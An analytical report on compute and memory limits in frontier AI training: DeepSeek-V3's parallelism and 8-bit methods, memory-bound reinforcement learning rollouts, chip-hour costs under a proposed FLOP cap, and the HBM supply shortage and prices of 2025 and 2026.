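DeepSeek first divided the model's layers into 16 consecutive stages, with 128 chips for each stage, and passed the data from one stage to the next. It avoided tensor parallelism, the most demanding way of dividing the work, which splits individual matrices across chips. The chips would have had to exchange results inside every layer, and NVLink was too slow for that.

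DeepSeek then limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Without the limit, a token's eight experts might be on eight different servers. The sending chip transmits the token once to each server, and NVLink carries it to the right chips inside, so traffic on the slower network depends on the number of servers rather than the number of experts. The limit therefore halves the traffic in the worst case. Eight experts picked at random would be on 5.3 servers on average, so the typical saving is probably closer to a quarter. However, the router cannot always use the eight experts it scores highest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company removed the limit in its successor models after redesigning how it divides the work.

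Doing communication and arithmetic at the same time saved the most time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds pieces of the batch into both ends of the 16 stages, so each chip always has two pieces to work on, one in its forward pass and one in its backward pass. The chip computes on one while the other's data is traveling. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says this hides nearly all of the communication. Without the overlap, each step would have taken almost twice as long.

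DualPipe leaves some of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data, which left the matrix circuits in those units almost idle. The chips also had to wait when a batch entered or left the stages. Zhao and colleagues measured this wait at 2.1 of the 19.9 seconds in each training step.

DualPipe also takes extra memory, since the chips must hold two copies of the model's parameters. DeepSeek's layout already had two copies of every expert before DualPipe doubled them, because each stage had 128 chips and spread its experts over 64. Every chip also held its stage's full share of the 17 billion parameters outside the routed experts. If each copy of the weights had its own gradients, the whole training state took up roughly 40 TB, about a quarter of the cluster's HBM. DeepSeek had spare memory and used it to reduce communication,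 which a cluster near the 110-chip minimum could not do.

DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for most matrix products, which doubled the chips' peak speed. It also reduced traffic by sending tokens to their experts in 8 bits and returning the results in 16, so a round trip took three bytes per number instead of four. Storing activations in 8 bits saved memory.

The drawback is lower accuracy. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2 percent in DeepSeek's test with large random matrices. DeepSeek's engineers therefore moved the partial sums, after every 128 values, to circuits that could add them in 32 bits. They also gave each small group of numbers its own scaling factor, so that one extreme value would not reduce the precision of a whole matrix. They kept attention, the router and several other sensitive parts at higher precision.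 DeepSeek tested this method on two smaller models, with 16 billion and about 230 billion parameters, and their loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training.

It is hard to tell how much time the 8-bit arithmetic saved. DeepSeek's sparse model reached 39 percent of the 16-bit peak, while Korthikanti and colleagues reached 54 percent training a dense model in 16-bit. The sparse model's overheads thus outweighed the gain from lower precision.

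### When data movement limits a run

DeepSeek had these problems with a run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimate that a three-month run on H100s could reach about 2 × 10^28 FLOP before data movement made it inefficient, however well engineers arranged the run.

They modeled a simplified transformer made up only of large matrix products, and used a program to search for the fastest way to divide it among the chips. A developer trains the model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the best ratio for dense models. Total FLOP then equals 120 times the square of the number of parameters, so a model with ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the arithmetic and needs about a hundred times as many chips to finish in the same three months.

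However, the matrices and the batch do not grow a hundredfold, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every matrix product. As the pieces shrink, the arithmetic falls faster than the data. For example, halving every dimension of a product cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. Beyond a certain run size, the chips spend much of their time waiting for HBM or the network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set this limit where utilization falls below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain.

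The developer could still go further by buying more chips and accepting lower utilization, up to a point. Training steps have to follow one another, and so do the layers within a step, and each matrix product takes some minimum time, or latency, to start and to exchange results. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account of the same work, gives the resulting maximum:

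parameters ≤ training time × batch size / (80 × layers × latency)

The 80 is 20 tokens per parameter times four delays per layer (two matrix products, each in both directions). In a three-month training run with 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes 2 × 10^31 FLOP to train, however many chips are used.

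Capped runs are far below both limits. A run of 10^24 FLOP is 20,000 times smaller than 2 × 10^28 FLOP, DeepSeek-V3 is about 6,000 times smaller, and a run of 10^26 FLOP is 200 times smaller. At the same latency, the delays across DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers would add up to at least 2 milliseconds per training step, while a step took almost 20 seconds.

A developer could finish a capped run in much less than three months. In the simplified formula behind the model, the efficient limit grows with the square of the time available. It would fall to 10^24 FLOP only if the run had to finish in about 15 hours. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider such estimates accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude, so that time could be anywhere from a few hours to a few days.

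The result is very sensitive to batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assume batches of 4 million tokens, with modest growth for larger models. Epoch AI finds that the efficient limit rises to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP if batches can grow as fast as another group's experiments suggest. That group's formula gives a batch size of 27 million tokens for a run on as much text as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. DeepSeek used 63 million for most of the run, which suggests that the limit may be higher than the original estimate. However, each of the model's experts processed only about 2 million tokens per batch.

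Other assumptions make the limit too optimistic. In the model, chips never fail, all experts receive equal numbers of tokens, and each token goes to only one expert. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight, and its communication would have taken half of the running time, at a scale thousands of times below the limit, if DeepSeek had not overlapped it with computation. The limit therefore applies to developers who can do this as well as DeepSeek did. A less experienced team could lose much of its computing power to data movement in a run of any size.

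Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also assume that chips have plenty of memory, because very large runs use very large clusters. That assumption may not hold for a capped run on a few fast chips.

### Sparse models, small batches and newer chips

These limits suggest that pretraining under a cap is mainly compute-bound. This is least certain for sparse models, because each expert processes only a fraction of the tokens. A dense model needs about 300 tokens per copy of the weights to keep an H100 busy. In DeepSeek-V3, an average expert receives one token in 32, so the chips sharing a set of experts need about 9,600 tokens between them.

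In Zhao and colleagues' communication tests, each chip processed 4,096 tokens at a time. If DeepSeek's chips did the same in training, 64 of them would supply each expert with about 8,200 tokens. Each of an expert's matrices has 7,168 rows and 2,048 columns. With 8-bit inputs and a 16-bit result, multiplying the tokens by one of these matrices in the forward pass would take about 2,250 FLOP per byte moved, nearly four times what the H800 needs to stay compute-bound at 8 bits.

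The products that compute the weight gradients have less margin, because the chip must read and rewrite a 32-bit gradient for every weight. They do about 1,250 FLOP per byte, which is above the corner of the roofline for 8-bit arithmetic on both the H800 (591) and Rubin (about 920). With 4-bit inputs the figure would rise to about 1,550, but Rubin's corner at that precision is 1,823, so these products would become slightly memory-bound. A developer could fix this by processing two sequences at a time, since Rubin has room for more activations.

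Small batches would make the problem worse, but developers near the cap have been using larger ones. DeepSeek increased its batch from 13 million tokens to 63 million. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the US company Arcee AI, trained with a batch that grew to 134 million tokens. The team used Muon, a newer optimizer, partly because it works well with large batches.

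Matrix products are only part of the running time, however. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, Nvidia's engineers measured their share at about 70 percent for the dense Llama model with 405 billion parameters, but under 50 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The rest includes work that faster arithmetic does not shorten, such as sorting tokens by expert, starting many small operations, and steps that mostly move data. For instance, to convert activations to 8 bits, an H800 reads them from HBM and writes the smaller numbers back, then reads those again for the multiplication.

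So far, newer chips have sped up both parts. Nvidia reports that each B200 reaches 1,048 trillion FLOP per second when training DeepSeek-V3 in its racks of 72. DeepSeek's H800s reached 432 trillion, counted the same way. The B200 is 2.4 times as fast in practice, close to its gains in both 16-bit arithmetic (2.5 times) and memory bandwidth (2.4 times).

Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic is 8.9 times as fast as the H800's, but its memory bandwidth is only 5.7 times as high. If half of the running time on the H800 depended on arithmetic speed and half on bandwidth, Rubin would train DeepSeek-V3 about seven times as fast. The run would still get cheaper, though somewhat less so than if bandwidth had risen as much as arithmetic speed.

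### Comparable runs in 2026

Arcee's Trinity Large is closer to the proposed cap than DeepSeek-V3. It has 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 13 billion. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The two models in *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash and Pro, took more compute to train.

The table applies DeepSeek-V3's 13 bytes per parameter to all four models. This figure is probably too high for the newer models, because Muon keeps one running average per weight where Adam keeps two. The times assume that every run gets the same share of peak 8-bit speed as DeepSeek-V3 did.

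| | DeepSeek-V3 | Trinity Large | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters, billions | 671 | 400 | 284 | 1,600 |
| Active parameters, billions | 37 | 13 | 13 | 49 |
| Tokens, trillions | 14.8 | 17 | 32 | 33 |
| Training FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Model state, TB | 8.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 20.8 |
| H800s to hold the state | 110 | 65 | 47 | 260 |
| H800s to finish in 90 days | 1,230 | 500 | 940 | 3,640 |
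| Rubins to hold the state | 31 | 19 | 13 | 73 |
| Rubins to finish in 90 days | 140 | 56 | 105 | 410 |

In every case, meeting the deadline takes more chips than holding the model state does, but the ratio is smaller on Rubin. For Trinity Large, it falls from nearly eight to three.

Better utilization would shrink the margin further. At half of peak 8-bit speed, 20 Rubins could finish Trinity Large's run in 90 days, and 19 would be needed just to hold the state. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size, trained only up to 10^24 FLOP, would need 15 Rubins to finish in that time but 31 to hold its state. Memory would therefore roughly double the number of chips needed to start the run. The extra chips would also do arithmetic, so the run would finish in six weeks instead of three months and use about the same number of chip-hours. A developer who could rent the chips or use them for something else afterward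 would pay little more for the run.

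## Reinforcement learning runs: when training waits for memory

During pretraining, chips stay busy because they process thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning (RL), which developers use to turn a pretrained model into a reasoning model, the model has to write long answers before it can learn from them. It writes each answer one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

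### How a model writes its own training text

DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to DeepSeek-V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program gave each answer a reward, mostly for being correct. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

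The weight update makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in the other answers less likely. The updated model then writes a new set of answers, in a phase called the rollout.

Ma and Patterson divide text generation into two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chips process the whole question at once, much as in pretraining, and are often compute-bound. During decode, they produce the answer and must read the weights again for every token. Large models also have to be split across several chips, which exchange many small messages during decode, so the delay of each message matters more than the bandwidth of the links.

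The chips also read the KV cache, a record of the text so far. In each layer, attention relates the newest token to every earlier one using two sets of numbers per token, called keys and values. The chips store these in the cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and the chips normally read all of it to produce the next one. Reasoning makes the cache large because it produces many tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 Think, an open reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote answers averaging over 10,000 tokens during RL.

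### How many answers a chip must write at once

Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per weight, and a 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes. If the chips write B answers in parallel, they read each weight once and use it B times. Leaving out the KV cache:

arithmetic intensity = (2 × parameters × B) / (2 × parameters) = B FLOP per byte

An H100 needs about 295 FLOP per byte to be compute-bound, so it must write about 295 answers at once.

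Lower precision speeds up generation but doesn't change this number much, because an H100's arithmetic speeds up too. Gholami and colleagues report that even 4-bit weights usually have little effect on accuracy when a model is in use. RL is more sensitive, because the software that generates answers and the software that learns from them must assign nearly the same probability to each token. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that computing just the last layer in 32 bits raised the pass rate at which training leveled off, from 52 to 61 percent. The benefit was small once they improved the rest of their method.

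Mixture-of-experts models must generate many more answers at once to avoid waiting for memory. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 9,400 per copy of the model, because an average expert receives only one token in 32. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers per round for R1-Zero and divided them among several copies, so the expert layers were probably memory-bound throughout, and increasingly so as answers finished.

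Writing more answers in parallel does not reduce how much KV cache the chips must read per answer, because every answer has its own cache. In the original transformer design, each attention head has its own keys and values, and the chips do about one FLOP for each byte of cache they read. Developers have shrunk the cache by letting heads share keys and values. The first two columns below apply to the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, with 80 layers and 64 heads. In each of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V3 stores one compressed set of 576 numbers per token, which all 128 heads share.

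| | Separate keys and values | Shared by groups of 8 heads | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache per token | 2.6 MB | 0.33 MB | 0.07 MB |
| Cache for 10,000 tokens | 26 GB | 3.3 GB | 0.7 GB |
| FLOP per byte of cache read | 1 | 8 | about 240 |

A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of HBM. The 70-billion-parameter model's weights take up 140 GB, which leaves room for about 150 answers of 10,000 tokens if groups of eight attention heads share their keys and values. With memory full, the chips do about 39 FLOP per byte read, which limits them to 13 percent of peak speed. More memory would allow a larger batch but help little. Each token of an additional answer takes 166 billion FLOP and 3.3 GB of cache reads, so the ratio can't exceed about 51 FLOP per byte, or 17 percent of peak speed.

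DeepSeek's design mostly removes this ceiling, but using the compressed cache takes extra arithmetic, which would count toward a cap. Its 512 chips could have held several times as many answers as they generated, but DeepSeek wanted only that many before updating the model.

Larger batches can improve the final result of training. Khatri and colleagues found that a model trained with batches of 2,048 answers learned more slowly than one trained with batches of 768 but eventually reached a higher pass rate. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives 8,000 answers per step as typical for a model with 32 billion parameters, though developers split the answers among many groups of chips.

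Larger batches also don't make a single answer finish sooner. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its entire HBM. If it does so for every token, an answer of 32,768 tokens (R1-Zero's initial limit) takes 13 minutes.

### How much time generation takes

In most published measurements, generation takes more than half the time of each RL step. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured 65 to 72 percent. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites figures of about 70 percent, 85 percent and, for long answers, over 90 percent. The share is lower when answers are short.

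Generation takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and learning takes 6, so generation accounts for only about a quarter of the arithmetic. If it takes 70 percent of the time, each of its operations takes on average about seven times as long as one in the rest of the training step.

*SortedRL* (2026) names memory bandwidth as the main limit on generation speed, but the chips also wait for the longest answers. In one step that *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 99 percent of the answers were finished within 30 seconds, but the last took 123 seconds. The two problems are related because a chip writing only a few answers does only a few FLOP for each byte of weights it reads.

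Developers can avoid much of this wait by using separate pools of chips for generation and learning. The generating chips start new answers whenever old ones finish, and the learning chips update the model as soon as they have a full batch, so some answers come from slightly outdated versions of the model. Khatri and colleagues let the learning chips get up to eight updates ahead of the generating chips and found that training was much more efficient than when they alternated between generation and learning in large rounds. They used 80 GB200 chips, 64 for generation and 16 for learning.

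Separate pools also keep the KV cache from having to share HBM with the gradients and optimizer values. *NgramRL* (2026) describes GPU memory as already full when generation and training share the same chips. DeepSeek used the same chips for both in R1-Zero, but moved models out to host memory or disk after each phase.

However, the learning pool must hold the whole model state even when it has little to do. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, the team used 20 eight-chip servers for generation and 8 for learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the learning pool was the smallest configuration that would fit in memory, yet its chips waited for answers 75 percent of the time. Memory capacity did increase the number of chips in this run, although the team suspected they could have divided the model more efficiently.

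Speculative decoding also speeds up generation. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them in one pass, so the chips read the weights once for several tokens. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, this made generation 1.54 to 1.77 times as fast and whole training steps 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast, with no visible effect on learning. DeepSeek also used a form of speculative decoding for R1-Zero. The method uses extra arithmetic to save memory traffic, since the chips also process predictions that turn out to be wrong. *NgramRL* avoids the memory use of a draft model by taking its predictions from the main model's earlier answers to the same questions.

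### Chip-hours per FLOP

Three documented runs give a rough idea of how many chip-hours RL takes for each FLOP that would count toward a cap. The table compares them with DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.

| | DeepSeek-V3 pretraining | R1-Zero | Olmo 3 Think, 32B | ScaleRL, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | 512 H800s | 224 H100s | 80 GB200s |
| Chip-hours | 2,664,000 | 101,000 | 97,000 | 1,500 |
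| Tokens, billions | 14,800 | 28 to 53 | 19 | up to 11 |
| FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 to 2.0 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^21 | up to 7 × 10^20 |
| Trillion FLOP/s per chip | 343 | 29 to 54 | 14 | up to 130 |
| Share of 16-bit peak | 35% | 3 to 5% | 1.4% | up to 5% |

R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps of 512 answers, or 5.3 million answers. The lower estimate assumes 5,355 tokens per answer, the average in a dataset that DeepSeek later built largely from an RL-trained model's answers. The upper estimate assumes 10,000. For each token, the chips did 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate it, 2 to compare the model with an earlier version of itself, and 6 to train on it.

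The other two runs did not need the comparison with an earlier version. Olmo's chip-hours include a short stage of another kind of training before RL. Its FLOP count leaves out any answers the team generated but did not train on, so the true speed was probably somewhat higher. ScaleRL is a training method developed by Khatri and colleagues. Its column covers roughly the first 1,000 steps of a typical experiment, with every answer at the maximum length. Their largest run took 100,000 chip-hours.

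R1-Zero took 6 to 12 times as many chip-hours per FLOP as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, on the same kind of chip. Both FLOP counts leave out attention, and including it would narrow the gap a little. The Olmo run took about 25 times as many chip-hours per FLOP.

Leading companies may do better. Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and 5 to 20 percent for RL when it estimates their training costs. The midpoints differ by a factor of two. These are assumptions rather than measurements, but they come from analysts who track the large companies, and the Olmo team openly reported its idle chips. A ratio between 2 and 12 seems more likely for a competent developer than Olmo's 25.

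RL therefore costs more than a FLOP cap suggests. MIRI's draft would let a developer train an existing model further with up to 10^23 FLOP. At R1-Zero's speed, using that whole allowance on RL would take between 500,000 and a million H800-hours. Pretraining a new model up to the main limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 810,000 H800-hours at DeepSeek-V3's speed. Using the smaller allowance could thus cost about as much as using the larger one, with a tenth of the operations. This assumes that regulators count the operations used to generate answers, as the draft's wording suggests. If they counted only the learning step, a developer could do two-thirds more RL under the same limit.

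RL would also benefit less from faster arithmetic. On a chip that did arithmetic ten times as fast but had the same memory bandwidth, the large matrix product from the earlier example would run about nine times as fast. An RL step that spent 70 percent of its time on memory-bound generation would still take 73 percent as long as before, even if everything else became ten times faster. Cheaper memory bandwidth, or software that uses less of it, would help RL most.

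But a developer doesn't have to use the whole allowance. R1-Zero reached 77.9 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, up from 15.6 percent before RL. The RL training used at most 2 percent of the 10^24 FLOP limit and about an eighth of the chip-hours needed to pretrain up to that limit. At this scale, memory-bound generation adds somewhat to the cost of a capped run but doesn't account for most of it.

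### How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning

Published figures for RL's share of training range from about 1 percent to well over half. At the low end, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 chip-hours for the released model's RL run, out of about 53,000 for all recorded training stages. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's RL used 3.75 percent as many chip-hours as its pretraining. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the final post-training stages took about 8 percent of the total.

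Morrison and colleagues attribute 17 percent of the Olmo 3 project's chip-hours, or about 1.4 million, to RL. More than 90 percent of those hours went to experiments and failed runs rather than final runs. A newcomer who can copy a published method would avoid some of this work.

The share is probably much higher for the newest models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week RL campaign for Beam, a model from the US company Reflection. The campaign used up to 10,496 GB300 chips, with 8,576 for generation and 1,920 for learning, and produced over 100 million answers. If every chip ran for the full four weeks, that comes to about 7 million chip-hours.

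Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly the same as DeepSeek-V3's. At the speed Nvidia reports for training DeepSeek-V3 on B200s, it would take about 900,000 chip-hours. Even if Reflection pretrained at half that speed and used only half of its RL capacity on average, RL would still have taken about twice as many chip-hours as pretraining.

Less direct evidence supports the same conclusion. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, so their improvement came from later training. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, the software company Cursor used more compute on RL for its coding model Composer 1.5 than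 was used to pretrain the underlying model.

These examples don't establish an industry average. Epoch AI considers the public data on RL scaling thin and thinks RL has probably become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3. RL's share of training also depends on the unit, because RL takes more chip-hours per FLOP. A model could have most of its chip-hours in RL and still have most of its FLOP in pretraining. If a capped developer copied Beam's balance between pretraining and RL, memory bandwidth would affect the cost of the run more than arithmetic speed would.

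## The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Memory is getting more expensive just as training is becoming more dependent on it. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects HBM's average price to rise 2.2-fold in 2027, compared with a 1.35-fold rise from 2023 to 2025. Large customers have also booked much of manufacturers' future output, so a newcomer may struggle to buy HBM at all.

### From glut to shortage

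In early 2023 the memory industry held 31 weeks of inventory, far more than it needed, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, and conditions returned to normal only in 2024. Demand for HBM then grew rapidly. The US memory maker Micron estimated that the HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. In May 2025 the spot price of DRAM, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, began to rise steeply.

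Cloud companies sped up their construction of AI data centers in the second half of 2025. The resulting demand for HBM reduced the capacity for other DRAM until the whole market ran short, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook*. Memory makers could not easily serve both markets because the same production lines make HBM and the standard DRAM in servers and PCs (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*). In December, *Memory supercycle builds as HBM demand lifts Samsung, SK hynix earnings* (Jo, 2025) reported a 420 percent jump in DRAM prices.

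In 2026 AI also drove up demand for ordinary DRAM directly. AI agents do much of their work on a server's main processors, and Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, found that AI data centers now have one main processor for every two AI chips, up from one for every four. Each main processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks has 1.5 TB of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports these figures and Counterpoint's estimates for the third quarter, when DRAM revenue was 4.7 times as high as a year earlier but the number of bits shipped grew by only about 4 percent. Nearly all of the increase in revenue therefore came from higher prices.

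TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices, including HBM, to rise another 15 to 20 percent in the fourth quarter, according to 박 (2026) in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. In late November, The Korea Daily's *Memory Semiconductor Shortage* (2026) reported that large technology companies were still struggling to secure supply. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory will make up 47 percent of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027.

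### Three sellers and four large buyers

The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung, along with Micron, make nearly all HBM. The table gives Counterpoint's estimates of their shares of the HBM market and TrendForce's estimates of their shares of the whole DRAM market.

| Share, percent | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 58 | 21 | 21 |
| HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 50 | 33 | 18 |
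| HBM shipments, 2026 (forecast) | 47 | 32 | 20 |
| HBM shipments, 2027 (forecast) | 39 | 40 | 21 |
| All DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 28.7 | 37.8 | 20.6 |

The revenue shares come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), and the shipment forecasts come from 권's *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (2026). Samsung may already be ahead in HBM revenue. 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix sold $7.6 billion. The estimate is rough because Bernstein inferred it from the export statistics of the Korean provinces where each company produces or packages its HBM.

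The buyers are about as concentrated as the sellers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90 percent of the world's HBM supply in 2025, by value. It multiplied the number of chips each company shipped by the HBM on each chip, added an allowance for Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, and compared the result with a total supply of about $31.6 billion. That left at most about $3 billion of HBM for everyone else. The companies do not publish chip volumes, so Epoch AI inferred them, partly from revenue.

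The same four companies used more than 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins HBM to processors, but only about 12 percent of the advanced processor dies. Epoch AI concludes that HBM and packaging were the main bottlenecks for AI chips in 2025. AI companies can get more processor dies by outbidding phone and PC makers, who use most of that capacity. But AI companies already buy nearly all the HBM, so any increase has to come from new production.

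### Why output grows slowly

HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many dies at once. HBM needs more of them because its vertical connections take up space on every die and makers lose more dies during production. Wafers that could yield 100 GB of ordinary DRAM would therefore yield only 25 to 33 GB of HBM.

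Some of the losses come from stacking, because one bad die or connection can ruin a whole stack. If each die had a 99 percent chance of working once stacked, 92 percent of 8-die stacks would work, 89 percent of 12-die stacks, and 85 percent of 16-die stacks. Makers keep their yields secret, but Ahn Ki-hyun of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association says that yields tend to drop with each new generation. 东方财富网's *HBM现货价格飙至长协五倍* (2026) quotes Ahn and reports that HBM4 still has lower yields than HBM3E, so each finished stack uses up more DRAM.

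HBM must also pass each customer's tests before its maker can sell it in volume. TrendForce said in June that problems with HBM4's data signals had delayed SK Hynix's qualification and pushed mass production back to the third quarter. SK Hynix used some of the idle capacity to make ordinary server and low-power DRAM. AI chip designers build their products around a particular memory generation, so a delay like this can also delay the chips.

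Memory makers could once increase output without new factories by fitting more bits on each die. DRAM density now improves so slowly that they need more factories. A new one costs $15 billion to $20 billion and typically takes several years to start production, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Counterpoint expects most of the major new factories to begin production only in 2028.

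HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for wafers, and in 2026 ordinary DRAM became more profitable. Makers and customers negotiate HBM prices once a year, so those prices did not rise with the rest of the market. TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* found that by the first quarter, a wafer of HBM brought in less revenue and less profit than a wafer of server DRAM. In June, Korean media reported that SK Hynix was slowing its switch to HBM4 and moving capacity to ordinary DRAM (Chiang, 2026, *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push*).

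The third-quarter figures suggest that a wafer of HBM earned less than half as much as a wafer of other DRAM. If Micron kept its 18 percent share, Bernstein's estimates imply total HBM revenue of about $20 billion, a tenth of the $193 billion that TrendForce gives for all DRAM. But HBM takes up about a fifth of the makers' wafers, according to a Samsung executive cited in 金融界's *集邦咨询预计2027年存储器供应持续吃紧，同年HBM混合平均售价同比增幅可达121%* (2026).

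The same executive expects HBM's share of wafers to rise to nearly 30 percent in 2027. The makers presumably expect higher HBM prices and do not want to lose Nvidia as a customer. If their total wafer capacity stayed the same, HBM output would grow by about half and ordinary DRAM would lose an eighth of its wafers.

Some of the slow growth may be deliberate. IDC (2026), a market research firm, writes that the large producers are putting advanced products and profits ahead of volume. Only three companies sell HBM, so each can limit output without losing many customers.

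### Prices in dollars per gigabyte

Memory makers usually quote prices per gigabit. The table converts the main prices from the second half of 2026 into prices per gigabyte, which is eight gigabits. The averages and 2027 ranges for each generation come from TrendForce, and the average for all DRAM comes from Counterpoint.

| | Per gigabit | Per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| All HBM, 2026 average | $1.74 | $13.92 |
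| All HBM, 2027 average (forecast) | $3.84 | $30.72 |
| HBM3E, 2027 (forecast) | $2.30 to $2.50 | $18.40 to $20 |
| HBM4, 2027 (forecast) | $3 to $5 | $24 to $40 |
| HBM4E, 2027 (forecast) | over $5 | over $40 |
| SK Hynix's HBM4 for Nvidia (reported) | $4 | $32 |
| SK Hynix's HBM4 for Broadcom (reported) | $4.50 | $36 |
| SK Hynix's HBM4 for AMD (reported) | $5 | $40 |
| Samsung's HBM4 (reported) | $4 to high $4s | $32 to about $39 |
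| HBM3E, contract, August 2026 (reported) | $1.27 to $1.78 | $10 to $14 |
| HBM3E, spot, August 2026 (reported) | $7.29 | $58 |
| All DRAM, average, third quarter of 2026 | $1.90 | $15.20 |

At the average prices, the 288 GB of HBM on a Rubin chip would cost about $4,000 in 2026 and $8,800 in 2027.

In August mt.co.kr's *HBM and foundry prices also rise.. Samsung Electronics' semiconductor 'double boost'* (2026) reported that HBM prices were expected to rise 44 percent in 2027. By the end of September TrendForce expected a rise of 121 percent, because it thought the shortage would last longer and more of the HBM sold would be the expensive HBM4. In November it slightly lowered its forecasts of the average price in 2026 and 2027, to $13.36 and $29.60 per gigabyte, which left the expected rise almost unchanged.

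Prices for individual customers are less certain. The investment bank Cantor heard SK Hynix's prices from industry contacts at a trade fair in August, according to 박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*. In October an analyst at the Korean brokerage Eugene Investment & Securities said that SK Hynix had discussed lower prices than its competitors for some of its HBM4, but had since raised them to the low $3 range per gigabit, or around $25 per gigabyte. That is well below the $32 Cantor reported for Nvidia, which was the lowest of its three prices. The two accounts may describe different customers or orders, and neither company has confirmed any price.

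HBM now costs less per gigabyte than DRAM on average, although each gigabyte takes three to four times as many wafers. To match DRAM's revenue per wafer at $15.20 per gigabyte, HBM would have to sell for $46 to $61 per gigabyte. By this rough measure, even the HBM price forecast for 2027 is too low to make HBM the better use of a wafer. Memory makers can therefore credibly threaten to produce something else, which gives them a strong position in price negotiations.

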